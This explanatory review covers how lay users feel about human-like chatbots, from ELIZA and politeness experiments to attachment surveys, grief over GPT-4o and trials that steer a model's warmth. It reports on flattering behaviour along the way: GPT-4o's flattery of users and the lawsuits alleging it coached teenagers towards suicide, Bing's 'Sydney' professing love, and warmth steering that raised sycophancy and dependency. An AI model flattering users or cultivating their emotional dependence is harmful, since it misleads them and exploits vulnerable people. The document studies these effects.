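# How lay audiences respond emotionally to human-like AI conversation, and how this shapes their beliefs about AI risk

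## Why do people respond to a talking machine as if it were a person?

In human-like conversation, a computer program uses the cues of a person, such as fluent talk, first-person speech, humour, warmth or a voice. Chatbots that run on artificial intelligence (AI) have made this an everyday experience for lay audiences, meaning people with no professional or technical training in AI. Psychologists and communication researchers study what these people feel in such conversations and whether the feelings alter their risk beliefs, which are judgements of how likely or severe a harm from AI is. Interest in reactions to talking machines goes back to a computer program from the 1960s, while research on feelings and risk grew separately out of disputes over nuclear power and other hazards.

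### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote the program ELIZA between 1964 and 1966. People typed to it on an electric typewriter, which also printed its replies. In a dialogue Weizenbaum published as a typical example, a user types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here" and ELIZA prints "Your boyfriend made you come here". She adds that he calls her depressed, and ELIZA prints that it is sorry to hear it.

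The program produced these replies by matching keywords, without any knowledge of boyfriends or depression. Weizenbaum (1966) explained the method with the sentence "It seems that you hate me", in which the keyword was "you". Each keyword had a set of templates, and one template for "you" matched any sentence that had "you" somewhere in it and "me" at the end. The template split the sentence into four parts: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". A second rule then put "What makes you think I" before the third part and "you" after it, which gave "What makes you think I hate you". The same rules would have worked with "admire" or "owe" in place of "hate". When the program found no keyword, it printed a stock remark such as "please go on" or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

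This return to an earlier remark produces the most lifelike moment in the published dialogue. The user, thinking about her father, types only "Bullies", and ELIZA prints a question about whether this has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come there. As Weizenbaum (1967) pointed out in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, every other line from the machine responds only to the line just before it, so readers who notice a thread running through the conversation have supplied it themselves.

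ELIZA's psychotherapist manner helped people respond to it as if it were a person. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025), who work on the original source code found in MIT's archives in 2021, stress that ELIZA was a general system and that the therapist was only one script for it, called DOCTOR. A Rogerian therapist, who mostly turns patients' statements back to them, can seem ignorant of the world without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose. Weizenbaum wrote that this assumption is the speaker's own, and that the speaker then credits the other party with knowledge and insight. Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum built the program as a platform for research on how people interpret and misinterpret what they hear, and never set out to invent the chatbot.

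The most famous evidence of ELIZA's power is a story about Weizenbaum's secretary, which he told in more than one way. In the 1967 paper, she has watched him work on the program for a long time and asks to try it. After a few sentences she turns to him and says, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" Weizenbaum presented this as a sign that the program kept up the illusion of understanding. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, she simply starts conversing with the program, and he uses the story to illustrate how deeply people became emotionally involved. Berry and Ciston (2024) reprint a passage from the book beside the older text. In a recording broadcast by the podcast 99% Invisible, Weizenbaum initiates the conversation by asking her to his office and sitting her down at the keyboard, then looks over her shoulder.

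In both printed versions of the story, Weizenbaum's secretary knew she was typing to a machine, but no version gives her reasons for wanting to be alone. She may have felt that the program understood her, or she may have disliked writing about herself while her employer read along, as she might have with a diary. Later writers have often merged her with the "young lady" of the published dialogue, though Berry and Ciston found no proof that they were the same person. Drafts in the archive also suggest that Weizenbaum tidied up that dialogue before printing it.

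Weizenbaum wrote in his 1967 paper that, before a first session, he had people imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist, pretend they were talking to one, and stay in that role throughout. The program's replies quickly got worse when people stepped out of the role. So some of what looked like spontaneous faith in the machine was people playing a part he had given them.

Some people confide in a program even when they know it is a machine. Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program* describes a session in which the computer scientist Andrei Yershov typed that he was tired from travelling. When the program asked about his family, he confided intimate worries about his wife and children, although several people were watching and he knew he was writing to a machine. According to IEEE Spectrum, users' sense of intimacy persisted even after Weizenbaum had explained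 how the program worked. In 1966 he had written that a program's magic "crumbles away" once somebody explains it in plain language. Both observations can be right, because an explanation may correct what people believe about a program without changing how they feel when it answers them.

Later writers used the term ELIZA effect for the tendency to read understanding or feeling into a program because of what it says. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, quoted by Berry and Ciston, described people who "read far more understanding than is warranted" into words that a computer has strung together. The effect is a form of anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. Weizenbaum put it more harshly in 1976, writing that brief contact with a simple program could bring about "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".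 That description fits the early users who, by his account, were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, but it fits Yershov and the secretary poorly, because both knew they were talking to a program.

These reactions led Weizenbaum to believe that computers ought not to do certain tasks even if they can, and he detested the idea of computerised psychiatry, as Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* recounts. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, replied that using programs as psychotherapists would be moral if it cured people. Weizenbaum worried that people hand over their trust and judgement too readily, which can happen even if a machine has no aims of its own. Many present-day warnings about AI are about machines that do have such aims.

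### Politeness towards a computer

Anecdotes cannot show how common it is for people to respond to machines socially. In the 1990s Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass of Stanford University took established findings about how people treat one another and reran the studies with a computer in place of one of the people. Their thesis, "computers are social actors", was that everybody responds socially to social cues from a machine, automatically and without noticing. They reasoned that human brains evolved in a world where only living creatures gave such cues, and have not had time to adapt. They distinguished this response from anthropomorphism, because their participants did not believe that computers had feelings and firmly denied having treated them socially.

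People tend to rate someone's performance more kindly when that person asks for the rating than when a third party does. Nass and colleagues tested whether people are similarly polite to computers. Students worked through 20 facts with a computer tutor and then took a test, after which the computer evaluated their answers and praised its own teaching. One group then rated the tutor on the same machine, and another did so on an identical machine in a different room. To remove as many human cues as they could, the researchers gave the tutor no face or voice, and its text used "this computer" instead of "I". The average rating was still higher on the same machine (5.6) than on the other one (4.5).

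Only ten people were in each group, and the result has not held up well. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 participants in the Netherlands, following the original scripts, and found an average of 5.7 in both rooms. Heyselaar's preferred explanation is that a computer commenting on its user's work was novel in the early 1990s and no longer is. Alternatively, participants used to cloud services may have assumed the two machines were connected and been polite to both. Both averages are close to the "polite" score of the 1990s, which fits this second explanation, but comparing ratings from two countries thirty years apart is unreliable.

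The larger study is strong evidence against the idea that people are automatically polite to any computer. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, which provide the cues that the tutor lacked. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, a paper from August 2026, makes this argument about large language models, the systems behind current chatbots. It predicts that people will respond to them socially because they are still new and give stronger cues. If novelty causes the response, though, the response should fade. Heyselaar cites a study in which people talked with a chatbot for three weeks and rated it lower on intimacy and likability with each interaction.

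### Agency and experience

Mind attribution is judging that something can think and act, or that it can feel. A person can thank a machine without holding any view about its inner life. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) found in *Dimensions of Mind Perception* that people judge the capacity to think and act separately from the capacity to feel. In their online survey, 2,399 people compared characters two at a time on one of 18 mental capacities, such as the ability to feel fear (Science News, *Two dimensions of mind perception*). The characters included adults, a baby, animals, God and a robot.

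The researchers then looked for capacities whose ratings rose and fell together across the characters. The 18 capacities formed two groups, experience (including hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and joy) and agency (self-control, morality, memory, planning, communication and thought). Experience accounted for 88% of the variation in the ratings and agency for another 8%. The robot was rated moderate in agency and very low in experience. *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI* reviews this result together with later work on related moral questions. People tend to grant rights to things they think can feel and assign responsibility to things they think can plan and choose.

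People may attribute experience to a chatbot when it expresses sympathy, and agency when it produces a well-ordered plan. The difference matters for beliefs about danger because a machine could do harm without feelings if it had some capacity to act. *Feeling robots and human zombies* proposes that the kind of mind people perceive may also affect the uncanny valley, the unease that almost-human figures can arouse.

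### How a feeling becomes a judgement of risk

Most people cannot calculate the risk of a new technology, so they judge it by how good or bad the technology feels, a habit psychologists call the affect heuristic. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and colleagues, 2000) tested this by giving people information about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power. People who read that its benefits were high tended to judge its risks to be lower, despite reading nothing about them. High benefits often come with high risks, but people's judgements of the two moved in opposite directions, as one would expect if both came from a single feeling of like or dislike. Time pressure strengthened this pattern.

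Loewenstein, Weber, Hsee and colleagues (2001) argued in *Risk as Feelings* that feelings influence how people estimate a risk, but can also differ from that estimate and drive behaviour directly. A nervous flyer may fear the flight while knowing that the drive to the airport is more dangerous. Vivid and immediate threats provoke strong feelings, while a change in probability from, say, one in a thousand to one in ten thousand provokes hardly any. An unnerving conversation could therefore put someone off a chatbot for good without changing their estimate of the danger from AI.

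Some hazards cause more alarm than others with a similar death toll. Paul Slovic (1987), in *Perception of Risk*, summarised surveys in which people rated dozens of hazards on many qualities. Two clusters of qualities stood out, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread combines horror, lack of control and the potential for catastrophe, while unfamiliarity combines newness with effects that are delayed or hard to observe. Dread better predicted how risky lay people judged a hazard to be and how strictly they wanted government to regulate it, with both rising as dread increased. Nuclear power scored high on both dread and unfamiliarity. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked it the riskiest of 30 hazards, while experts, whose rankings followed expected deaths more closely, ranked it twentieth.

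These findings lead to opposite predictions about human-like conversation. A pleasant chatbot should make AI seem safer, because people judge what they like as less risky and daily use makes it familiar. An uncanny one, such as Microsoft's Bing chatbot "Sydney", which professed love for a journalist in 2023, should make AI seem more dangerous because it evokes dread and a sense that nobody is quite in control.

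Both predictions assume that feelings carry over from local attitudes, which concern the particular system someone has used, to global attitudes, which concern AI in general or its effect on society. But a user may find one chatbot charming and regard it as an exception. People also learn about AI's abilities from a conversation, whether or not they enjoy it. Someone who thought computers could not hold a sensible discussion, and then has one with a chatbot, has reason to think AI is more capable than they had believed. They could reasonably become both more hopeful and more fearful about AI, even if they enjoyed the conversation.

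Whether a study confirms either prediction also depends on which outcomes it measures. Five outcomes recur in this research, and they are easy to confuse.

| Outcome | A question that would measure it | What the answer is about |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of a system | Did this chatbot frighten you? | An emotion towards one system |
| Trust in a service | Would you rely on its advice about a medicine? | Willingness to depend on one product |
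| Estimated probability of harm | How likely is AI to cause a disaster in the next 30 years? | A risk belief |
| Worry | How often do thoughts about AI trouble you? | A recurring emotion about the future |
| Support for regulation | Should powerful AI systems need a licence? | A preference about policy |

One person's answers about AI can seem to conflict and still be consistent. A nurse might rely on a chatbot every day without fearing it, put the chance of an AI disaster at one in ten without worrying about it, and still want strict licensing. Another person might want the same licensing because they distrust technology companies, and have no opinion about disasters.

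## What do people feel when they talk with a human-like AI, and how common is each feeling?

Most Americans who use chatbots say the chatbots make no difference to their happiness or their relationships. A minority find comfort in these conversations, and between 6% and 10% of US adults report an emotional connection with a chatbot. Others feel uneasy or afraid. Some users grieved when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, withdrew a model they loved. Researchers know much less about awe, which they have hardly tried to measure.

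### How many people feel attached to a chatbot?

In three surveys of Americans between November 2025 and May 2026, headline figures ranged from 6% to 27%, but each survey measured something different. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, classed 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users". *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), found that 10% of adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot*, from the polling firm Verasight, found that 6% of adults had ever felt an emotional or romantic connection with one.

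The questions behind these figures differ a great deal. In the table, quotation marks indicate exact wording.

| Survey | Question | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagining the Digital Future Center, May 2026 | In the past six months, have you used AI for amusement, sharing your thoughts and experiences, personal advice, company when lonely, discussing feelings, roleplay or romantic chat? | Adult internet users | 27% had done at least one |
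| Same survey | "Do you consider AI to be a friend?" | The 27% | 31% yes, 15% "more complicated than that" |
| Same survey | Do you agree that "I feel emotionally connected to at least one AI tool"? | The 27% | 36% agreed |
| Gottfried and colleagues (Pew), February 2026 | Do you ever use AI chatbots for emotional support or advice? For companionship? | All adults | 10% and 4% |
| Verasight, November 2025 | "Have you ever felt an emotional or romantic connection with an AI chatbot?" | All adults | 6% yes |

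The 27% is an upper limit on emotional use, because someone who had only asked a chatbot for a funny poem would count towards it. Two-thirds of the group had used AI to entertain themselves, the most common purpose on the list. The Imagining the Digital Future Center still described the whole 27% as having "significant emotional or social interactions" with AI when it announced the results. Pew counted fun separately, and 25% of adults reported it.

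The surveys' results are much closer on narrower questions. In the Elon group, 38% had asked AI for advice on personal matters and 32% had discussed their feelings with it, or about 10% and 9% of all adult internet users. Both figures are close to Pew's 10% for emotional support or advice. A fifth of the Elon group had turned to AI when lonely, or about 5% of internet users, compared with Pew's 4% for companionship. About 8% of internet users call AI a friend.

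About 10% of internet users in the Elon survey agreed that they felt emotionally connected to an AI tool, compared with 6% in Verasight's survey. Growth in chatbot use over the six months between the surveys may explain part of the difference. The Elon figure may also be higher because people tend to agree with statements that a pollster puts to them, and because respondents had already answered questions about their personal uses of AI. Verasight's question mentioned romance alongside emotion, which may have put off some people who felt a friendly bond.

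OpenAI's estimate is far lower than any of these. In October 2025 the company reported that 0.15% of users in a given week send messages that "indicate potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT", according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. With more than 800 million weekly users, that was over a million people. The estimate is based only on messages from a single week, so it excludes people who felt attached but didn't show it in what they typed.

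All these surveys measure attachment with one or two questions, which cannot separate mild fondness from dependence. Researchers gave 168 ChatGPT users a longer questionnaire, of the kind psychologists use to measure attachment between people, and compared the answers with almost 20,000 of the users' messages. Users with high attachment anxiety, who tend to fear rejection or abandonment, depended on ChatGPT more and engaged with it more emotionally. But the questionnaire measures how someone relates to other people, so it may help predict a bond with a chatbot but does not measure one. Some randomised trials have measured attachment to the AI itself, with several questions repeated over weeks.

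### Comfort and indifference

Among people who use AI for personal purposes, pleasant feelings are much more common than unpleasant ones. In the Elon survey, 77% said they often or sometimes felt better after interacting with AI, and 65% felt comforted, while 28% felt confused, 17% felt judged and 16% felt worse. But the 77% includes people who only sometimes felt better, and users could also feel better because a chatbot completed a practical task, such as fixing a spreadsheet. On a more specific question, 51% agreed that talking to AI helped when they were stressed or upset.

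Talking to an AI seems to be comforting partly because no other person is involved. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026), a study of Reddit discussions, found that users valued a listener that was always available, did not judge them and put them under no obligation. One respondent to the Elon survey could cry to the chatbot "instead of bothering my husband and my friends and family". In the same survey, 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people, although only 31% had a lot of trust that their conversations were private.

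A warm voice can bring out social habits even in people who are testing the software. In 2024, OpenAI gave outside testers early access to a voice mode that sighed and paused for breath. According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, they thanked the chatbot more often than they had thanked earlier versions, and some told it "I'll miss you" when testing ended.

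Indifference is the most common answer to several survey questions, though it gets less attention than other reactions. Gottfried and colleagues asked whether chatbots helped or hurt people's happiness. Of all US adults, 8% said chatbots helped, 5% said they hurt and 36% said they did neither, while most of the rest did not use them. So nearly three in four users reported no effect. The answers about relationships were almost the same. In May 2026, Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't change their sense of social connection* found less favourable results. In that survey, 47% of adults reported no change, 16% a worse sense of connection and 10% a better one.

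These questions are about lasting effects, and someone can enjoy a conversation, or find it creepy, without becoming happier or unhappier in general. Elon's companion users are better evidence of indifference, because they had used AI for personal purposes and many still felt no bond. More than half did not consider the AI a friend, and one wrote of being ready to switch to a better tool "with zero emotional response".

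### Bittersweet and frightening conversations on Replika

Survey researchers seldom ask people whether a chatbot has frightened them. The best evidence on fear comes from users of Replika, an app launched in 2017 that offers a customisable AI friend or partner. Researchers collected posts made up to March 2023 in its largest Reddit community and extracted the text from more than 35,000 screenshots of conversations. They used software to group the conversations by topic, then sorted the topics into seven types of interaction.

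| Type of interaction | Share of screenshots | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate behaviour | 36% | Compliments, imagined hugs and kisses, sexual messages |
| Mundane interaction | 20.5% | Hobbies, clothes, plans for the day |
| Self-disclosure | 18.3% | Opinions, mental health, dreams and secrets |
| Play and fantasy | 12.5% | Stories, jokes, handing the chatbot an imaginary knife |
| Transgression | 5.5% | Insults, threats, talk of drugs or evil |
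| Customisation | 2.4% | Teaching the chatbot, altering its appearance |
| Communication breakdown | 0.9% | Glitches and scripted replies |

The researchers then used a second program to classify the emotion in the post that accompanied each screenshot. The program matched human judgements about 77% of the time. Joy was the main emotion in 48% of posts, followed by sadness (13%), surprise and love (12% each), anger (8%) and fear (7%).

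Users who shared more intimate exchanges expressed more love, but also more sadness. Moving from no intimate screenshots to all intimate ones was associated with a rise of about 7 percentage points in the share of a user's posts that were loving and 3 points in the share that were sad. The researchers called this mixture bittersweet and suggested that people turn to the chatbot because they are lonely, then feel sad that the closeness is not genuine. One user wrote, "I miss you…but you are not real."

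Fear was more common among users who disclosed more about themselves, by about 3.5 points on the same measure. The researchers also read the posts and found that fear often followed replies that hinted at consciousness. In one, Replika said it wished to become "a machine beautiful enough that a soul would want to live in it". The researchers linked this fear to the uncanny valley and argued that a machine can cause that unease by seeming to have a mind, not only by how it looks.

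The idea that people are frightened by a chatbot's apparent mind rests mainly on the researchers' reading of individual posts. The statistics alone do not establish it, because self-disclosure included conversations about mental health, which were even more closely linked to fear. Someone who posts about suicidal thoughts may be afraid for reasons unrelated to the chatbot's mind.

These percentages are also weak evidence about the general public. Replika's users had chosen a companion app, and the posts came from those who wanted to show a conversation to others. People are more likely to screenshot a startling reply than a dull one, while someone badly frightened may delete the app instead of posting. The software was also older and sometimes gave scripted answers. Among Elon's companion users, most of whom used ChatGPT, 15% said their chatbot at times made them feel less in touch with reality,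 which is a form of unease but different from fear of the chatbot.

### Hope, fear and awe in the same person

Many people feel both hopeful and worried about AI. In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, invited all its account holders to an interview conducted by a version of Claude. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* covers 80,508 interviews from 159 countries. About two-thirds of participants viewed AI positively overall, but participants raised an average of 2.3 distinct concerns each.

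Anthropic examined five pairs of hopes and fears, of which emotional support and emotional dependence overlapped most. Interviewees mentioned support as a benefit in 16% of interviews and dependence as a harm in 12%. At least one of the two came up in 22%, so about 6% included both, three times what one would expect if they were unrelated. An American graduate student had begun telling Claude things too private to tell a partner, and said, "It felt like I was having an emotional affair." Still, most people who valued the support did not mention dependence.

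The interview encouraged such pairs, because Claude first asked what people hoped AI would do for them and then how AI might develop in ways contrary to that hope. Anthropic argues that the order of questions would have affected all five pairs about equally, whereas the overlap ranged from 1.6 to 3 times the chance level. But the effect may have been uneven, because dependence is an obvious danger of emotional support and the second question would bring it to mind, while other hopes may have no obvious matching fear. The participants were also active Claude users, and Claude classified their answers. The interviews are good evidence that hope and fear can coexist, but not of how often they do among people in general.

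Most fears were about everyday concerns. Among participants, 27% worried about unreliable answers and 22% about jobs and the economy. Only 6.7% raised existential risk, the danger that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. A person can worry about AI and still be fond of a chatbot. One Elon respondent, who called ChatGPT "Bestie" and considered it a friend, had some fears about what AI would do in the future and thought it best to "stay on its good side".

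The evidence is weakest for awe. Psychologists generally define awe as a reaction to something so vast or extraordinary that people struggle to fit it into what they already know. A conversation with a capable AI could plausibly cause it, but the Elon, Pew and Verasight findings include no figure for awe. The nearest category in the Replika study was surprise, which covered both amazement and being startled.

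Some of Anthropic's interviewees made remarks that suggest awe. A software engineer in South Korea said, "Humanity has never dealt with something smarter than itself." A Japanese engineer described the first time AI seemed to surpass human quality in a business task, then mentioned leaving work on time that day to collect a daughter from daycare. The engineer may have felt awe, or relief at finishing early. Anthropic sorted the interviews by hopes, concerns and general attitude, so the results don't show how many people felt awe.

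### Grief over GPT-4o

The clearest case of grief followed OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o, a model known for its warmth and criticised for flattering users. It had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Users protested, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers. The Daily Dot reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, remarked on "how much of an attachment some people have to specific AI models" and called the sudden removal a mistake.

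On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models let people adjust settings such as warmth. The model's potential for harm may have been another reason. OpenAI officials had found it difficult to contain, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. By then GPT-4o was the subject of at least nine US lawsuits, two of which alleged that it had coached teenagers into suicide.

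BBC News' *She didn't expect to fall in love with a chatbot* (2026) profiles Rae, an American jeweller who first used ChatGPT for diet and skincare advice after a divorce. She named the chatbot Barry, held an impromptu wedding with it and came to call it her husband. She whispered the word because she knew how strange it sounded. "At first I think it was more of a fantasy," she said, "but now it just feels real." When she tried a newer model, she found it rude. The reporter heard from 41 people mourning GPT-4o, most of whom thought of it as a friend or confidant rather than a lover.

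Some of them also lost practical help. Twelve told the BBC that GPT-4o had helped with learning disabilities, autism or ADHD in ways that other chatbots could not. A woman with face blindness had relied on it to keep track of the characters in films. Losing this kind of help would upset even someone who felt no affection for the chatbot.

Two studies of #keep4o posts on X give some idea of how common grief was in the protest. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the August protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described dependence on it for work or other tasks. "I am in full grief mode today," one user wrote. Another, who had named the chatbot Rui, explained, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." For these users, another model with the same name and chat history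 would not have been the same companion.

Anger about losing a choice seems to have been largely separate from grief. Lai found that 52% of posts describing the change with words such as "forced" contained demands for users' rights, against 15% of posts with little or no such language. The posts with these words were no more likely to contain the language of mourning. Only 31 posts used such words, so the difference in demands for rights is suggestive at best. Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and used an AI model to classify them. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, and 29% cited users' rights.

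We can't tell from either study how many of GPT-4o's users grieved. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, and people who write for an audience may exaggerate. The number of people still using the model is also uncertain. BBC News and *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, Fortune, 2026) both converted OpenAI's figure of 0.1% to about 100,000 people, one by assuming 100 million weekly users and the other by assuming 100 million daily users. Since ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users the previous October, the true number could be several times higher. The percentage also understates the model's popularity among those who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers.

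The Elon survey asked companion users how they would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters. Of these users, 24% said they would miss it a lot, 40% a bit and 36% not at all. Those who would miss it a lot make up about 6% of adult internet users, close to Verasight's figure for emotional connection. But these users were predicting their feelings, and people often overestimate how long a loss will upset them.

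## Which features of a conversation strengthen or weaken these feelings?

A chatbot's warmth makes people more attached to it, but too much warmth makes them like it less. Talking about personal problems makes them rely on it more, and hearing beforehand that it is caring makes them feel closer to it. The evidence that giving a chatbot a voice has lasting effects is weak.

Surveys can't establish which features of a conversation strengthen or weaken these feelings, because people who want closeness may seek out warm chatbots. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning chatbots to people at random. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence on warmth, from two trials with 3,534 people in total. The team came mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute,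 a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

The researchers studied relationship-seeking AI, meaning a model that behaves as if it wants a bond with the user. Such a model jokes, expresses simulated emotion, claims to have experiences, reveals more about itself over time and shows interest in the user's life. Here, "warm" models are those the researchers pushed towards this behaviour, and "cold" models are those they pushed away from it.

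### How a steering vector sets a model's warmth

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through many layers of calculation before the model produces a word. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at a chosen layer to change the model's replies in a particular way.

To find a vector for warmth, Kirk and colleagues assembled about 16,000 examples, each pairing a warm reply with a cold reply to the same message. They then trained the vector to make warm replies more likely when it was added to the model's activations and less likely when it was subtracted. They could set the strength by multiplying the vector by a number, λ, before adding it. The trials used λ values of -1 (coldest), -0.5, 0 (the model's usual behaviour), 0.5 and 1 (warmest).

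A written instruction to be friendly is simpler than steering a model, but users can easily override it. In simulated conversations, requests such as "act more like a tool" shifted the warmth of instructed models by about four points on a ten-point scale, compared with less than a quarter of a point for steered models. A separate group of 297 people confirmed that the replies seemed steadily warmer as the steering setting rose, with little loss of coherence.

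For the longer trial, the researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults to match the census on age, gender and race. Each signed up to talk with one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other trial, 1,506 people each talked with one version in a single session and answered more questions about a month later. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss their emotional lives or debate UK policy, and gave half of the models notes on the user's earlier conversations.

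### Liking fades while attachment grows

The table shows how far warm models differed from cold ones in the four-week trial, in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| What people rated | Warm models compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (could be chance) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
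| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Relying on the AI, or wishing to between sessions | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Warm models began with an 11-point advantage in engagement, but it had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Over the month, warm models' scores fell by about 3 points as people tired of them, while cold models' scores rose by nearly 4 as people grew to like them. Developers often train models on which replies people prefer in short exchanges. Kirk and colleagues point out that this method measures warmth when it is most appealing, and so overestimates how much people will enjoy it later.

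Sadness at the end of each week's conversations, which the researchers call separation distress, rose by about 2 points a week in every group, and faster with warm models, while enjoyment and feelings of connection and understanding fell. This suggests that novelty doesn't explain all of a warm chatbot's pull, because if it did, sadness should have faded too.

Some of this increase has a simpler explanation. Most of it came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the AI permanently, and 93% of them said they had enjoyed the study. They might answer that question differently about a permanent end than about a weekend break, even if their attachment had not changed since the week before.

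The researchers also tested attachment through people's behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either finish at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye. In the four-week trial, 44% said goodbye, and the odds of doing so were twice as high as after a single session. Goodbyes were most common with moderately warm models but also fairly common with the coldest one, so warm and cold models did not differ on average. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest model, 16% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

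Psychologists who study addiction distinguish "liking" an experience from "wanting" more of it, because a person can have one without the other. Kirk and colleagues plotted each person's liking and separation distress over the month and found that 23% wanted the AI more while liking it less, which they call a signal of dependency. The proportion was about 4 percentage points higher with warm models than with cold ones, or one extra person for every 23 who used a warm model. When people discussed emotional topics with a warm model, there was one extra case for every 11 people, compared with those who debated policy with a cold model.

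The 23% covers everyone in the trial, including people who spent a month discussing policy with a cold model. The researchers classified people only by whether each line went up or down, however slightly, and separation distress tended to go up for everybody. Someone whose enjoyment dipped a little and who felt sad in the last week would therefore count. The last week affected the groups in much the same way, so the small difference between them is better evidence than the 23% that warmth encourages dependency.

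People felt slightly better (by 2.5 points) straight after talking with a warm model than after talking with a cold one, but this benefit shrank over the month. At the end, the two groups did not differ in depression, anxiety, loneliness or social connection. This fits the Pew survey, in which most chatbot users reported no effect on their happiness.

The trials are a limited guide to ordinary use. They ran between April and June 2025 and used Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model far smaller than the leading models at the time. A more capable model might hold people's interest for longer or claim friendship more convincingly. Participants were also paid, chose from a fixed list of topics and stopped after ten minutes, whereas the people who grieved for GPT-4o had chosen it and talked to it for as long as they liked.

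Most of the figures also compare warm models with deliberately cold ones that few people would meet in a commercial product. The researchers scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that the typical 2025 model was about as warm as their own model at a setting of 0.28. The step from there to a moderately warm model is much smaller than the step from a cold model to a warm one.

Steering a model to be warmer also made it more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. Scores on sycophancy tests rose from 37% for a version colder than any in the trials to 89% for a version warmer than any in the trials. Some people may have become attached to a model because it agreed with them. The trials can't separate that from the effect of jokes or simulated affection, although the distinction would matter to a company that wanted a friendly chatbot that didn't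 flatter users.

### Personal topics and memory

The topic of conversation affected some of these feelings more than the model's manner did. Discussing emotional and personal matters rather than policy raised reliance on the AI by 8.6 points, three times the effect of warmth. It also raised comfort in sharing personal thoughts by 6.7 points and intentions to seek AI companionship by 7.5. The gap in reliance widened over the four weeks, although people found the emotional conversations less helpful than the political ones.

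After a month, people who had discussed emotional matters were in very slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 of a standard deviation) than those who had debated policy. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations did no direct harm but took up time that people could have spent on something more useful. They base this on the finding that people who discussed emotional topics for a month ended up no worse off than people in the single-session trial, who had talked only once. But the researchers had not randomly assigned people to one trial or the other.

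Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, found a much larger rise in attachment, of 33 percentage points over five weeks. They asked 89 people to use ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for at least ten minutes a day on social and emotional matters, while another 60 kept to their usual habits. One suggested activity was to try to build a friendship or deep emotional relationship with the AI, and people who tried this for weeks may have felt they should report some success. The researchers also favoured lonely people when recruiting because they hoped to see a larger effect. The result shows how attached people can become when they set out to form a bond, but it is weak evidence about people who enjoy using a chatbot for practical tasks such as tax returns.

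Memory of past conversations had surprisingly little effect. It made people see the AI as more like a friend by 3 points, but it didn't change how much they liked it. Among people whose model had no notes from past conversations, those with a warm version rated it 13 points higher for seeming to remember them. As with ELIZA, people seem to have imagined some of the continuity themselves.

### Belief that AI is conscious

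Using a warm model for a month also affected what people thought about AI in general. At the end of the trial, Kirk and colleagues asked how conscious AI assistants seem during a conversation, and people who had used warm models gave ratings 11 points higher than those who had used cold ones. The difference was 4.9 points on questions about whether AI assistants really are conscious, have feelings, know that they exist, are hurt by insults and are pleased by thanks. Most people in every group still thought that AI was not conscious. Whether believing that AI has a mind makes it seem more threatening is a separate question.

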